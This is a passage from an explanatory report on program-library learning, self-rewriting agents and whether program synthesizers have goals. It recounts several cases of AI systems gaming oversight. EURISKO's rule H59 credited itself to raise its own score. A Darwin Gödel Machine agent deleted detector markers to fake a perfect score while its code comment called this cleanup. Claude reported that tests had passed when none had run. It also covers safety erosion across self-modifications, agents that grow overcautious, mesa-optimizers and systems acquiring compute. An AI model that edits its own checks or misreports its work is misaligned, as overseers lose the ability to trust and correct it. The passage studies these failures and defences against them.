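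The number of equivalent forms grows exponentially, so this step takes a lot of time and memory even though DreamCoder stores the forms compactly. If a task has several solutions, DreamCoder counts whichever one is shortest after rewriting with the new entry. It discards entries that help with only one task, and it takes new entries only from solutions to real tasks, not invented ones.

Bowers and colleagues' tool, Stitch, builds the fragment directly. It starts with a blank and fills it in piece by piece, for example from "3 + ?" to "3 + ? × ?". Adding a piece never increases the number of places where the fragment fits, so Stitch can calculate the most that any completed version could save and discard a fragment that can't beat the best one found so far.

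Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method and used about a hundredth of the memory, usually with equal or better compression. But *AbstractBeam* (2024) notes that Stitch gives up some compression for this speed. On its own, Stitch can't learn operations like `map` or recognise that 2 × 8 and 7 × 2 both double a number.

Later systems rely more on language models. LILO uses a model to help solve tasks and compresses the solutions with Stitch. TroVE has a model write Python functions that might be reused, and LEGO-Prover has one write lemmas, which are small proved statements that other proofs can use. An auditor can recalculate a compression score, but has no equivalent check for a model's judgement that a function or lemma looks useful.

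### How a library can mislead an auditor

A change to one entry changes what every program that calls it does, whether the call is direct or through other entries. Suppose someone edits *sort* in the four-operation list language so that it also removes duplicates. "Sort, then double" now turns [3, 1, 3] into [2, 6] instead of [2, 6, 6], although nobody has edited that program. The change to *sort* may be right for one caller and wrong for all the others.

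Such effects are hard to see when library entries build on one another. Stitch learns one entry at a time and rewrites the whole collection of programs with it before looking for the next, so later entries can use earlier ones. On eight sets of technical drawings, this made programs that Stitch had not learned from between 2.6 and 11.6 times shorter on average, so a reader would have to look in the library to see much of what they did.

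The entries also need not match any human concept, and a good name helps only when they do. For example, f passes the compression test even though nobody has a word for "3 plus the product of two numbers". Stitch can also miss a familiar concept such as doubling, because people write it in different ways.

### Whether programs reuse the library

Checking an entry once saves work only if programs actually reuse it, and early systems based on language models hardly reused anything.

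In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined LEGO-Prover's published logs. The system had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only one appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in more. TroVE ended up with 15 functions after 3,201 mathematics questions. Two of them, which test for prime numbers and perfect squares, accounted for all three cases of successful reuse.

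Both systems had reported better results than simpler methods, so something else must have helped. In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), the same researchers ran LEGO-Prover with three other language models and found no lemma reused word for word in 273 successful proofs. They also found no sign that lemmas copied with small changes helped with more than one problem. Each LEGO-Prover attempt used about 6 to 14 times as much computing as an attempt by a simpler method with no library. LEGO-Prover's advantage disappeared when both methods had the same computing budget.

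TroVE's advantage nearly disappeared too. Its developers had reported 20% accuracy, against 12% without a library. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell et al., 2025) gave both methods 15 model calls per question and fixed a flaw in how TroVE chose its answers. TroVE then scored 25%, against 24% without a library. This may be partly because the questions are varied and Python's standard libraries already cover much of what they have in common.

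Newer systems do reuse their libraries. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) learned lemmas from one set of mathematical problems and tested them on another. On average across three areas of mathematics, proofs of the new theorems used 58% of the lemmas, and 71% of the successful proofs used at least one. DreamProver groups similar lemmas and looks for a more general one that covers each group, which may be why its lemmas transfer better.

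In *VeriBase*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a library of functions and theorems in Lean from verified solutions to 3,835 programming tasks. The library raised three language models' average success rate on other verified-programming tasks from 63% to 73%. Adding smaller libraries made for each benchmark raised it to 78.5%. The models had 30 minutes per task with or without a library, so extra time doesn't explain the gain.

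In one case, VeriBase had saved a function for finding the largest number in a list, with theorems about it, from a task about seating people in a waiting room. A model later used them to solve a problem about overlapping intervals in 213 seconds, after running out of time without the library. But only 173 of 661 successful solutions named a theorem from the library, and 117 named a function. These are minimum figures, because Lean can also use a theorem that the solution doesn't name.

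A larger library is not necessarily more useful. Both teams also tested a version of their system that skipped most of the work of merging and generalising entries:

| Test | No library | Large, poorly organised library | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamProver, 154 inequalities | 55 solved | 53 solved | 104 solved |
| VeriBase, 100 programming tasks | 69 solved | 65 solved | 85 solved |

VeriBase's poorly organised library had 17,145 entries, and the full system's had 5,940. The losses compared with no library are small and could be due to chance, but the gap between the last two columns is large. An auditor would also prefer the smaller library, so it is the better choice here for both safety and performance.

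### EURISKO and the rule that took credit

EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat began designing in 1976, is the best early warning about libraries that rewrite themselves. It searched for new concepts in areas such as mathematics and chip design, and for new heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding more concepts. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that it helped design the fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982.

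EURISKO gave each concept and heuristic a worth score of up to 1,000 and recorded who or what had created it. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, every concept at first listed Lenat as its creator, but a growing number later listed the heuristic that had produced them.

One of the first heuristics EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, a score that was supposed to measure how useful a heuristic was. Lenat couldn't see what was so good about H59, so he watched it closely and found that it raised its score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the system made a highly rated conjecture.

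This was hard to prevent, because the heuristics could edit all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. Lenat eventually moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the system could not modify. EURISKO also created another heuristic to delete all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. By luck, that heuristic was one of the first EURISKO deleted.

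EURISKO also made changes throughout its own code without checking that they were safe. One of its rules was to replace a function with a faster one that could often do the same job. In Lisp, the language EURISKO was written in, `EQUAL` tests whether two lists have the same contents. The faster `EQ` tests whether they are the same object in memory, so it returns false for two separate copies of a list. EURISKO replaced `EQUAL` with `EQ` in various places, and Lenat writes that most of these replacements were bugs, although a few changes of this kind improved the code.

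Lenat saw it as a strength that other entries could inherit a change without anyone working out all its effects. In practice, while working on the war game, he went through the results about every 12 hours, deleting bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He claimed about 60% of the credit for the win and gave EURISKO the rest.

DreamCoder's library entries cannot edit their own compression scores, because the entries only compute results and separate software calculates the scores. A general AI whose programs can write files could lose this protection if those files included its library records. If such a system removed its least-used lemmas, as DreamProver does, it should take its usage counts from finished proofs and store them where no library entry can change them.

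### How to control changes

**Write a contract for each entry.** A contract consists of an entry's preconditions and postconditions. VeriBase approximates this by storing functions together with theorems about them. One example is a function that merges two sorted lists. Zhang, Li and colleagues show three theorems about it:

- The result is sorted if both inputs are.
- Every item in the result comes from one of the inputs.
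- If no item in the inputs is below some limit, no item in the result is either.

A function that always returned an empty list would also satisfy all three, so these theorems would not catch someone replacing the merging function with it. The contract also has to require that no items get lost. That requirement would also catch the faulty edit to *sort*.

Proving contracts used to take a lot of work. The seL4 operating-system kernel needed over 200,000 lines of proof for about 7,500 lines of code. VeriBase's general library cost about $431 in model fees for 1,609 functions and 3,239 theorems, or about nine cents an entry. However, only 918 of the functions have a theorem that refers to them directly, which leaves the other 691 without a contract of their own.

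**Changing an entry means re-checking everything that depends on it.** If the new version meets the old contract, a caller whose proof relies only on that contract remains correct. Callers whose proofs rely on other details need new proofs, and callers without proofs need their tests run again. This can take a long time for an entry near the bottom of the library, because it has many direct and indirect callers.

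VeriBase automates much of this work. In one case, it generalised a function that inserts a number into a list ordered by last digit to handle lists ordered by any property. An AI agent changed the function first, then the theorems about it, and then the code and proofs that used either. Lean checked the result. The general version also had to behave like the original when the chosen property was the last digit.

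When VeriBase merges new entries into the library, it compiles the affected parts after each batch and repairs or undoes edits that fail. At the end, it compiles the whole library and checks for unfinished proofs and unauthorised assumptions. Generalising and merging cost only about $62 of the $431 spent, and the rest went to solving the original tasks. But Zhang, Li and colleagues kept the libraries fixed during their tests, so they did not measure how well these checks and repairs work when entries change while other programs are using them.

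The library should keep old versions of its entries. Each program should record which version of each entry it was checked with, and move to a new version only after passing the checks again. If the edited *sort* became version 2, existing programs would go on using version 1, which keeps duplicates. Keeping old versions makes the library larger and the search wider. Programs can also stay on a version with a known fault, so fixing a security flaw requires a list of every program that still uses the faulty version.

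**The system can remove rarely used entries.** DreamProver keeps its library below 100 lemmas by dropping the least used when it is full. VeriBase rejects candidates unless something similar appears in at least three tasks. Removing an entry takes little work, but the system must first confirm that no current program depends on it, and may have to rediscover it later. Usage is also a poor measure of importance for safety, because an emergency shutdown routine should be one of the least used entries.

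## Checking an agent that rewrites its own code

A program library can grow without changes to the software that manages it, but a self-rewriting agent edits the code that determines its later behaviour, including, in some designs, the code that chooses its next edit. An auditor who has approved one version needs a reason to believe that the approval will still hold for the next version and after many more rewrites.

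Researchers have tried two rules for deciding whether an agent should accept a change to its own code. A Gödel machine makes a change only after proving that the change raises its expected utility, the average score it can expect under a formal statement of its goal. Newer agents test each change on benchmarks and use the scores to decide. Proof gives a much stronger guarantee, but the working systems rely on benchmark scores.

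### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One part works on the task and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs about the whole program, including itself. It starts from axioms (statements it may assume without proof) about the hardware, the initial code, the environment, the resources that actions use, and the utility function.

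The proof search tries small programs that write proofs and propose new code. These programs can add a line to a proof only by stating an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording something the machine has just observed about its own state. Since they can't write an invalid line, the machine needs no separate proof checker. The new code may replace any of the old software, including the proof search.

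The machine makes a change once it has proved that switching now gives higher expected utility than continuing to search. The expected utility of searching includes the chance of finding a better change later, so the machine won't take a small gain that would rule out a larger one. Some of these proofs could be easy. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of a subroutine, which is worth the brief installation time regardless of the exact utilities.

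The guarantee depends on the axioms, so a machine with a badly chosen utility function will make changes that provably raise the wrong quantity. The machine also has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, which rules out nearly all improvements to an agent built around a language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how its model was trained, so the only way to find out is to try the tool.

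### Löb's theorem

Another problem arises if the new version will also act on its own proofs. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved an action safe in a proof system T, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The agent can't prove in T that whatever T proves is true, so it can't conclude that the successor will act safely just because the successor will only do what T proves safe.

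The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any standard proof system strong enough for arithmetic. If T proves "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then T also proves P itself. ("Provable" here means provable in T.) The proof goes like this:

1. Assume that T proves "if P is provable, then P".
2. Construct a statement L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Kurt Gödel's technique for writing statements that refer to themselves makes this possible.
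3. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too, because it is equivalent to L. T can also prove that L is provable, by checking L's proof. Together these give a proof of P.
4. T can carry out the reasoning in step 3, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
5. With the assumption in step 1, this becomes "if L is provable, then P".
6. But that is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L. It can therefore prove that L is provable, and step 5 then gives P.

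Suppose an agent and its successor both reason in a formal system T. To trust its successor to open valve 7, the agent must prove that if T proves opening the valve is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only if it can already prove that opening the valve is safe. The agent would have to check all its successor's actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor.

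T can't avoid this by proving that everything it proves is true. That proof would include the case where P is "0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem T would prove that 0 = 1.

The theorem shows only that an agent can't justify trusting T using T alone. The successor may still be safe, and people may have good reasons to trust T. This limit also makes a Gödel machine's proofs harder to find. Schmidhuber notes that a proof in favour of one change also covers the later changes that follow from it. But if the new version will base those later changes on its own proofs, the old version needs grounds for trusting those proofs.

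### Ways round the obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, now called the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. An agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let T1 be T with the extra axiom that everything T proves is true, let T2 add the same axiom about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T100 can approve a successor that uses T99, which can approve one that uses T98. After 100 generations, the agent uses plain T and can't approve another successor this way.

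Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave two constructions in which the chain never ends and no agent falls below a set level of proving power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses these and suggests two simpler alternatives, each of which gives up some of the freedom that made self-modification attractive. The successor could be an assistant that proves theorems but never acts, or the machine could be allowed to rewrite only certain parts of its code.

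Later work mostly relaxes the demand for certainty or changes the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief are subject to the obstacle, and proposes two that avoid it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this in *Understanding Trust* (2025), where they consider an agent that chooses a complete policy (a list of what to do in every situation) by its expected utility. Any policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. If only outward behaviour affects utility, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never has a positive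 reason to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because one calculation settles everything in advance, so no version of the agent has to trust another's reasoning. For an agent that decides one step at a time, their proof needs an extra assumption, roughly that the agent already believes its own decisions are good. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and present their theorems as preliminary sketches. Even a complete theorem of this kind would show only that an agent keeps the properties it has, so people would still have to make sure those properties were the right ones.

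### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with a single coding agent, a Python program that let the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet run commands and edit files. The model's weights never changed, so all the self-improvement took place in the code around it. Each round had three steps:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
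2. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code to make a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts a set of benchmark problems. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the software discards it.

The archive keeps agents that score worse than their parents, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents. A change that results in a low score is therefore less likely to spread, but it still can.

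After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the success rate on SWE-bench (real problems from Python projects) rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to replace a few words in a file instead of rewriting all of it, and to try several solutions and pick the best. These improvements also helped with another model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

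### A perfect score without a fix

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tried to use the system to fix a fault. In very long conversations, Claude sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when none had run.

To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's code added special markers to its log whenever a tool really ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for never imitating a tool call and another for using tools properly throughout.

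One agent legitimately scored 1.67, after its ancestors had learned to find fake tool calls and remove them from the output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but without fixing the fake tool calls. It had stopped writing the markers that the detector looked for, despite an instruction not to alter them.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues hid the scoring functions from the agents after finding that agents gamed the score more often when the functions were visible. But the functions relied on markers written by code that the agents could edit. EURISKO's rule H59 could similarly edit the records that determined its own worth.

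Because the change was in code, people could find out exactly what had happened, but they still had to know what the markers were for. A comment in the new code described the change as using a "structured format" in place of text markers, so a hurried reviewer might have mistaken it for routine cleanup.

### Successors in 2026

Later systems mostly improve how agents choose and make their changes. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine also evaluates an agent by how well its descendants perform, because a high score doesn't guarantee good descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has agents learn from several tasks at once, or from how an agent in another line of descent handled the same task.

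Scores for self-modifying agents have risen. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for Liu and colleagues' system on a set of 60 SWE-bench problems. Liu and colleagues' system also scored 93.3% on Polyglot. The systems used different language models, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from better self-modification.

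*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that can change more of themselves than those in the Darwin Gödel Machine. They can alter the procedure that turns test results into an instruction for the next edit, which people had written and fixed in the earlier system. Some hyperagents added a permanent memory and a record of which changes had helped. After evolving on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, hyperagents were also good at producing agents that grade Olympiad mathematics. Almost all of this benefit came from the part that makes changes, not the part that solves tasks.

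In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not change the tests or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tried letting the hyperagents improve that rule, but describe those results as preliminary. They don't claim to have shown self-improvement that speeds itself up.

### Why no automatic test is perfect

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic check can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any such check, there is a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so the check is wrong about that program.

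Neither adding randomness nor hiding the check solves this. Hiding the check makes the troublesome program harder to write, but the program still exists. A check can avoid ever accepting a bad change by requiring a proof, as the Gödel machine does, but Moser and colleagues show that such a check must miss infinitely many real improvements.

A check can be completely reliable about a score with a fixed time limit, because it can run each program until the limit. But the true score can fall while that measured score rises. In this example, based on their proof, an agent has ten tasks, and each version gives up two slow correct answers for one fast correct answer and one wrong one:

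| Version | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The check accepts every change, and this can happen without anyone cheating. Moser and colleagues recommend retesting periodically with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. They also note that their impossibility result doesn't apply to a check that consults a person.

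### How small risks add up

Suppose each accepted change has a 0.1% chance of breaking some property that nobody checks, such as asking for permission before deleting a file. The property survives *n* changes with probability 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. For 1,000 changes, this is 0.37. Adding a test that catches 90% of the breakages would cut the risk per change to 0.01%, and one that catches 99% would cut it to 0.001%:

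| Accepted changes | 0.1% risk each | 0.01% risk each | 0.001% risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.01% | 36.8% | 90.5% |

Reviewers who look at one change at a time could easily accept a 0.1% risk, but such risks add up over many changes, as do small losses of quality. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if an agent follows safety rules 1% less reliably in each generation, it will have lost about 40% of its reliability after 50 generations.

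The table is based on the assumption that every change carries the same independent risk and that nothing repairs the damage. A later change might restore the property by chance. But the risk could also be higher than the table shows, because safety measures take time and effort, and selection for high scores tends to remove such overhead. For example, an agent that skips permission checks may finish more tasks. Auditors can stop the damage from building up by retesting the property regularly and returning to an earlier version when the test fails, but only for properties they have thought of testing.

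Measurements of real agents are at an early stage. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents for up to 800 steps of learning from experience and found that they became less safe even when the experience was harmless. Including examples of refusals helped, but made the agents refuse too much. *SEABench* (2026) argues that earlier studies compared agents before and after such learning without showing that the learning caused particular failures, and offers a benchmark meant to trace each failure to the change that caused it.

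### What a fixed outside checker preserves

A checker that the agent can't edit can apply the same specification to every version. The risk of violating any property in the specification then doesn't depend on who wrote a change or how many changes came before it. If the checker requires proofs, the main remaining risk is a fault in the trusted base, which could affect every version.

An outside checker also avoids the Löbian obstacle. If the checker uses proof system T1 and every version of the agent uses T, the checker can approve any number of generations, because it never has to prove that its own proofs are reliable. However, people must take T1 on trust, and no version of the agent may adopt a proof system stronger than T.

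The agent must not be able to change the checker or the evidence the checker uses. The markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine show that protecting only the scoring code is not enough. The software that runs the tools could have kept its own log, outside the agent's reach. Some newer systems let the checker change. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, for example, improves its AI reviewer together with the coding agent, although a full benchmark run still follows the review. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns of evaluator drift, where the standard for judging the agent's changes shifts over time. But a checker that never changes will keep any mistakes in its specification, so people need a way to update it that the agent doesn't control.

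A fixed specification can also become outdated. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to speed up programs that handle permissions. The original program checked for permission before every protected action. A faster version saved the result and checked again only when the version number of the user's access token changed, and it passed all the tests. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone else could withdraw permission without changing that number. The faster version kept acting after permission was withdrawn, while the original still worked correctly.

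The researchers wrote new tests that revealed the fault, but this didn't always stop the unsafe program from running. In one experiment, they used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code to manage the archive and ran 48 separate histories. In 22 of them, the old scores kept an unsafe program ranked first, although each archive also contained a correct program. After the researchers updated the scores, all 48 histories ended with a program that passed the new tests. Three of those programs still acted without permission in separate tests that combined events in new ways.

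When every candidate fails, a common rule is to keep the current version. In 14 cases where the current program and both proposed repairs were unsafe, this rule left the unsafe program running. Returning to the original program made all 14 safe.

The original was also a better starting point for repairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave three models 42 faulty programs and six rounds to fix them. When the models edited the faulty code, 14 programs were still unsafe after the six rounds, compared with one when they edited the original. These precautions needn't cancel the benefits of self-modification. In the main experiment, full testing and reverting to earlier versions when necessary produced fully correct programs that still cost over 43% less to run, not counting the tests.

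### Comparison with updating a neural network

When an agent changes its code, an auditor can list the lines it added and removed, read them, and undo them one at a time. This is how people discovered that an agent had deleted its markers. Training a neural network usually changes a huge number of weights slightly, and a person can't interpret the individual changes. An auditor can restore the old weights, but can't remove one bad behavior and keep the rest of what the network learned.

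Retraining can also have unexpected effects. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that models became less safe after training on data they had generated themselves, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. Reading the training data would not have revealed the problem, so developers have to test the new model's behaviour. The paper suggests a short round of safety training after retraining.

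Code has less of an advantage when it surrounds a language model. An auditor can read every line that a Darwin Gödel Machine agent changes, but can't tell from those lines how the frozen model will respond to a new tool or instruction. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports another test, in which an agent relied too heavily on memories of past tasks. Telling the agent to decide independently raised its refusal rate for harmful coding requests from 54.4% to 66.9%. Nobody could have worked out the size of that effect by reading the instruction.

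A system like DreamCoder adds code to its library and then retrains its guidance network. A list of changed lines would show an auditor the additions to the library, but the auditor would have to test the retrained network again after every round.

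## Testing the claim that a program synthesizer has no goals

A self-rewriting agent has a goal because its designers give it a score to raise. Some researchers argue that general intelligence needs no goal, so a program synthesizer could become extremely capable without trying to achieve anything in the world. If they are right, an auditor could worry less about deception and attempts to gain power, and more about ordinary faults and misuse.

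### Intelligence as a tool

Chollet holds a strong form of this view. According to *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* (2024), Machine Learning Street Talk's summary of its podcast interview with him, he argues that intelligence is not dangerous in itself because it is only a tool for turning information into useful models. In his view, the danger depends on how people use it.

A weather model, for example, predicts rain without preferring sunshine, and making it more accurate doesn't give it a preference. To make it try to stop the rain, someone would have to add a preference for dry days, a way of choosing actions, and equipment for carrying them out.

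Chollet described intelligence a little differently in his 2024 interview with Patel. He compared it to finding a route across the map in a strategy game, where fog hides unexplored areas and each place stands for a situation that might arise. "Once you set a goal, it will tell you how to get there optimally," he said.

The difference matters for safety. A system that only builds models makes predictions, while a pathfinder also compares possible actions and picks the ones that lead to a goal. The pathfinder lacks only the goal itself, which a user can supply in one sentence. Most people who want a general AI want something closer to the pathfinder.

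The computer scientist Boaz Barak bases a similar distinction on how developers train language models. Most of the computing power goes into predicting the next word of existing text, which involves no actions in the world. In 2023 Barak gave the example of a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4, and put the predictor's share of the computing at 99.9%. That share is probably lower for newer models, because developers now use much more reinforcement learning. The figure also doesn't measure what each part does. If 0.1% of the computing turns a predictor into a trader, agency is a separate part, but adding it takes very little computing. Barak accepts that such agents are useful and doesn't claim that the distinction solves the safety problem.

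In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applies the idea to a whole economy of AI systems, which he calls comprehensive AI services. Each service does a limited job, such as translation, and some services develop new ones. The collection as a whole has general intelligence, and agents are just one kind of product. A program synthesizer fits this description well, since it takes a specification, returns a program and stops.

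Dividing up the work doesn't guarantee that the whole system has no goal, though. A company can pursue profit even if each department has a narrow job. Drexler acknowledges that researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in a collection of services. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) also suggests that AGI may come from a collection rather than a single mind, but its collection is a society of agents.

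Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that it makes little practical difference whether a system is one agent or a hundred if, from the outside, it behaves as though it were coherently pursuing a goal.

### Program search can find a planner

Suppose a user wants a program that finds the way out of a maze, and gives the synthesizer some mazes with their shortest routes. A ten-by-ten grid in which each square is either open or a wall has 2<sup>100</sup> possible layouts, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, so no program could store a route for each. But about fifteen lines of code can try every move, keep track of the squares reached, and stop at the exit. Such a program is a planner, and the synthesizer would produce it without being told to, because planning is the easiest way to solve the mazes.

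In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for an optimizer that another optimizer finds. They wrote mainly about neural networks, but their argument also applies to program search. The more varied the tasks, the more useful it is for a program to search for an answer when it runs, because nobody can work out every answer in advance.

The planner's goal may differ from the user's. If the exit was the nearest door in every example, "go to the exit" and "go to the nearest door" fit the examples equally well. Any program can be wrong about cases the examples don't cover, but a planner with the wrong goal is more worrying because it will find its way around obstacles to reach that goal.

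Readable code is an advantage here because an auditor can look for the line that checks whether the maze search is finished and see which door it refers to. This is harder if the program uses a neural network to rate each position, since part of the goal is then in the weights.

Library learning could also make planners more common in synthesized programs. If several solved tasks use the same search routine, a system like DreamCoder would tend to add it to its library. Later programs could then plan by calling a single function.

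### Are the shortest programs safe?

Many synthesizers are designed to favour short programs, and Chollet's symbolic descent reportedly searches for the shortest symbolic model that explains the data. This favours programs that plan over programs that store solutions. Storing 1,000 maze routes of 20 moves each, at two bits per move, takes 40,000 bits. A fifteen-line planner might take 3,000 bits, and it also solves mazes that weren't among the examples.

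Penalising slow programs disfavours planners, which search every time they run, but a mild penalty has little effect. A well-known rule from the computer scientist Leonid Levin adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length. The penalty for a planner that takes 10,000 steps would be only about 13 bits.

A stricter approach is to minimise the size of a circuit, which has to include hardware for every step of the computation. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain an optimizer with its own goal. Such an optimizer seems wasteful, because the circuit would need extra hardware to compute why doing the task serves that goal, as well as how to do it. Hubinger argued in 2019 that the smallest circuit for some tasks could contain such an optimizer, but his argument relies on strong assumptions, and the question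 remains open.

Christiano had already made a stranger argument in 2016, about the universal prior. This is an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far. Each program gets a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, where *n* is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The argument goes like this:

1. Some short programs simulate an entire universe with simple laws, and intelligent life might evolve in a few of these universes.
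2. The inhabitants could work out that someone elsewhere might be using the universal prior to make important decisions.
3. They could pick a place in their universe that is easy to specify, and write there a sequence that matches the other party's data.
4. The program "simulate this universe and read what is written in that place" then predicts the data correctly and keeps its weight.
5. When a prediction matters enough, the inhabitants write something false to influence the decision.

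A benign program could simulate our own universe and read the data from the right camera. Suppose it needs 300 bits for the laws of physics and 400 to locate the camera. If the other universe also needs 300 bits but its inhabitants chose a place that takes only 350 to specify, their program is 50 bits shorter and would have about 10<sup>15</sup> times as much weight. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, which is one good reason to doubt the conclusion. The inhabitants would also need enough computing power to predict our data, and a reason to do so.

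The best practical reply is that no computer can run this method, which MIRI describes as completely intractable. DreamCoder's searches ran for minutes per task, and no program can simulate the history of a universe in that time. A fixed time limit protects much better than Levin's rule, which would add a penalty of only 332 bits for a program that runs for 10<sup>100</sup> steps. But a time limit that rules out simulated civilisations still allows a maze planner, so the ordinary version of the problem remains.

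### Choosing what to compute

A synthesizer also has to decide how to use its computing time. DreamCoder, for example, chooses which programs to try first and which fragments to save. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that a system learns and solves problems better if it can choose which data to look at and which calculations to run. These choices are actions that serve an aim, so even a system that only answers questions would be partly an agent.

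That is true, but it doesn't make every search dangerous. A chess program chooses which moves to examine but never tries to get a faster computer, because its only options are chess moves. DreamCoder is likewise limited to trying programs in its language, so it can't rent another processor.

The risk grows when a system can change its own budget. Extra processors help with almost any search, so a system that could buy them would often solve more tasks by doing so. Operators can prevent this by limiting the system's permissions, but they might well let a synthesizer manage its own cloud computing because it would save them work.

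### Why people add goals

Drexler argued that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value beyond what services can provide, and that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. The first claim looks weaker now that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex are commercial successes. Drexler could fairly reply that a coding agent still provides a service, because a person sets the task. But as tasks get longer, people leave more of the decisions to the agent.

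In a talk called *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, describes a "huge commercial incentive" to build machines that can plan and achieve goals. Companies need such machines to automate some jobs. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI safety, treats intelligence, generality and autonomy as separate ingredients, but warns in an interview with the podcast network TWiT that companies are trying to combine them.

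Bengio's alternative, Scientist AI, would model what is true without pursuing goals in the world. This is close to Chollet's description of intelligence as a builder of models. But Bengio thinks current training methods produce hidden goals, so engineers would have to work to keep goals out, whereas Chollet thinks goals are absent until someone adds them.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

Chollet's own benchmark makes goals harder to separate from intelligence. The Decoder reported that he wanted its third version to assess agency, the ability to set and pursue goals independently. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the games, divides "agentic intelligence" into exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. It calls goal-setting "a cornerstone of autonomy". *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's contest, also listed "goal acquisition" among the new abilities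 the games would require.

In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, click on a square or undo a move, but gets no instructions and has to work out what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who are also new to the game.

This doesn't refute the tool view. The designers chose how to win each game, so the player has to discover a goal but doesn't have to invent one. Discovering a goal can be pure modelling, as when a detective works out what a burglar wants. But to finish a level, a system also has to adopt that goal and act on it.

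Chollet's pathfinder waits for a user to set a goal, which gives people a chance to check or refuse that goal. A system that does well on ARC-AGI-3 needs only a general aim, such as doing well in the game, and works out the specific goal for itself. An auditor who read the system's program beforehand would not find the specific goal in it.

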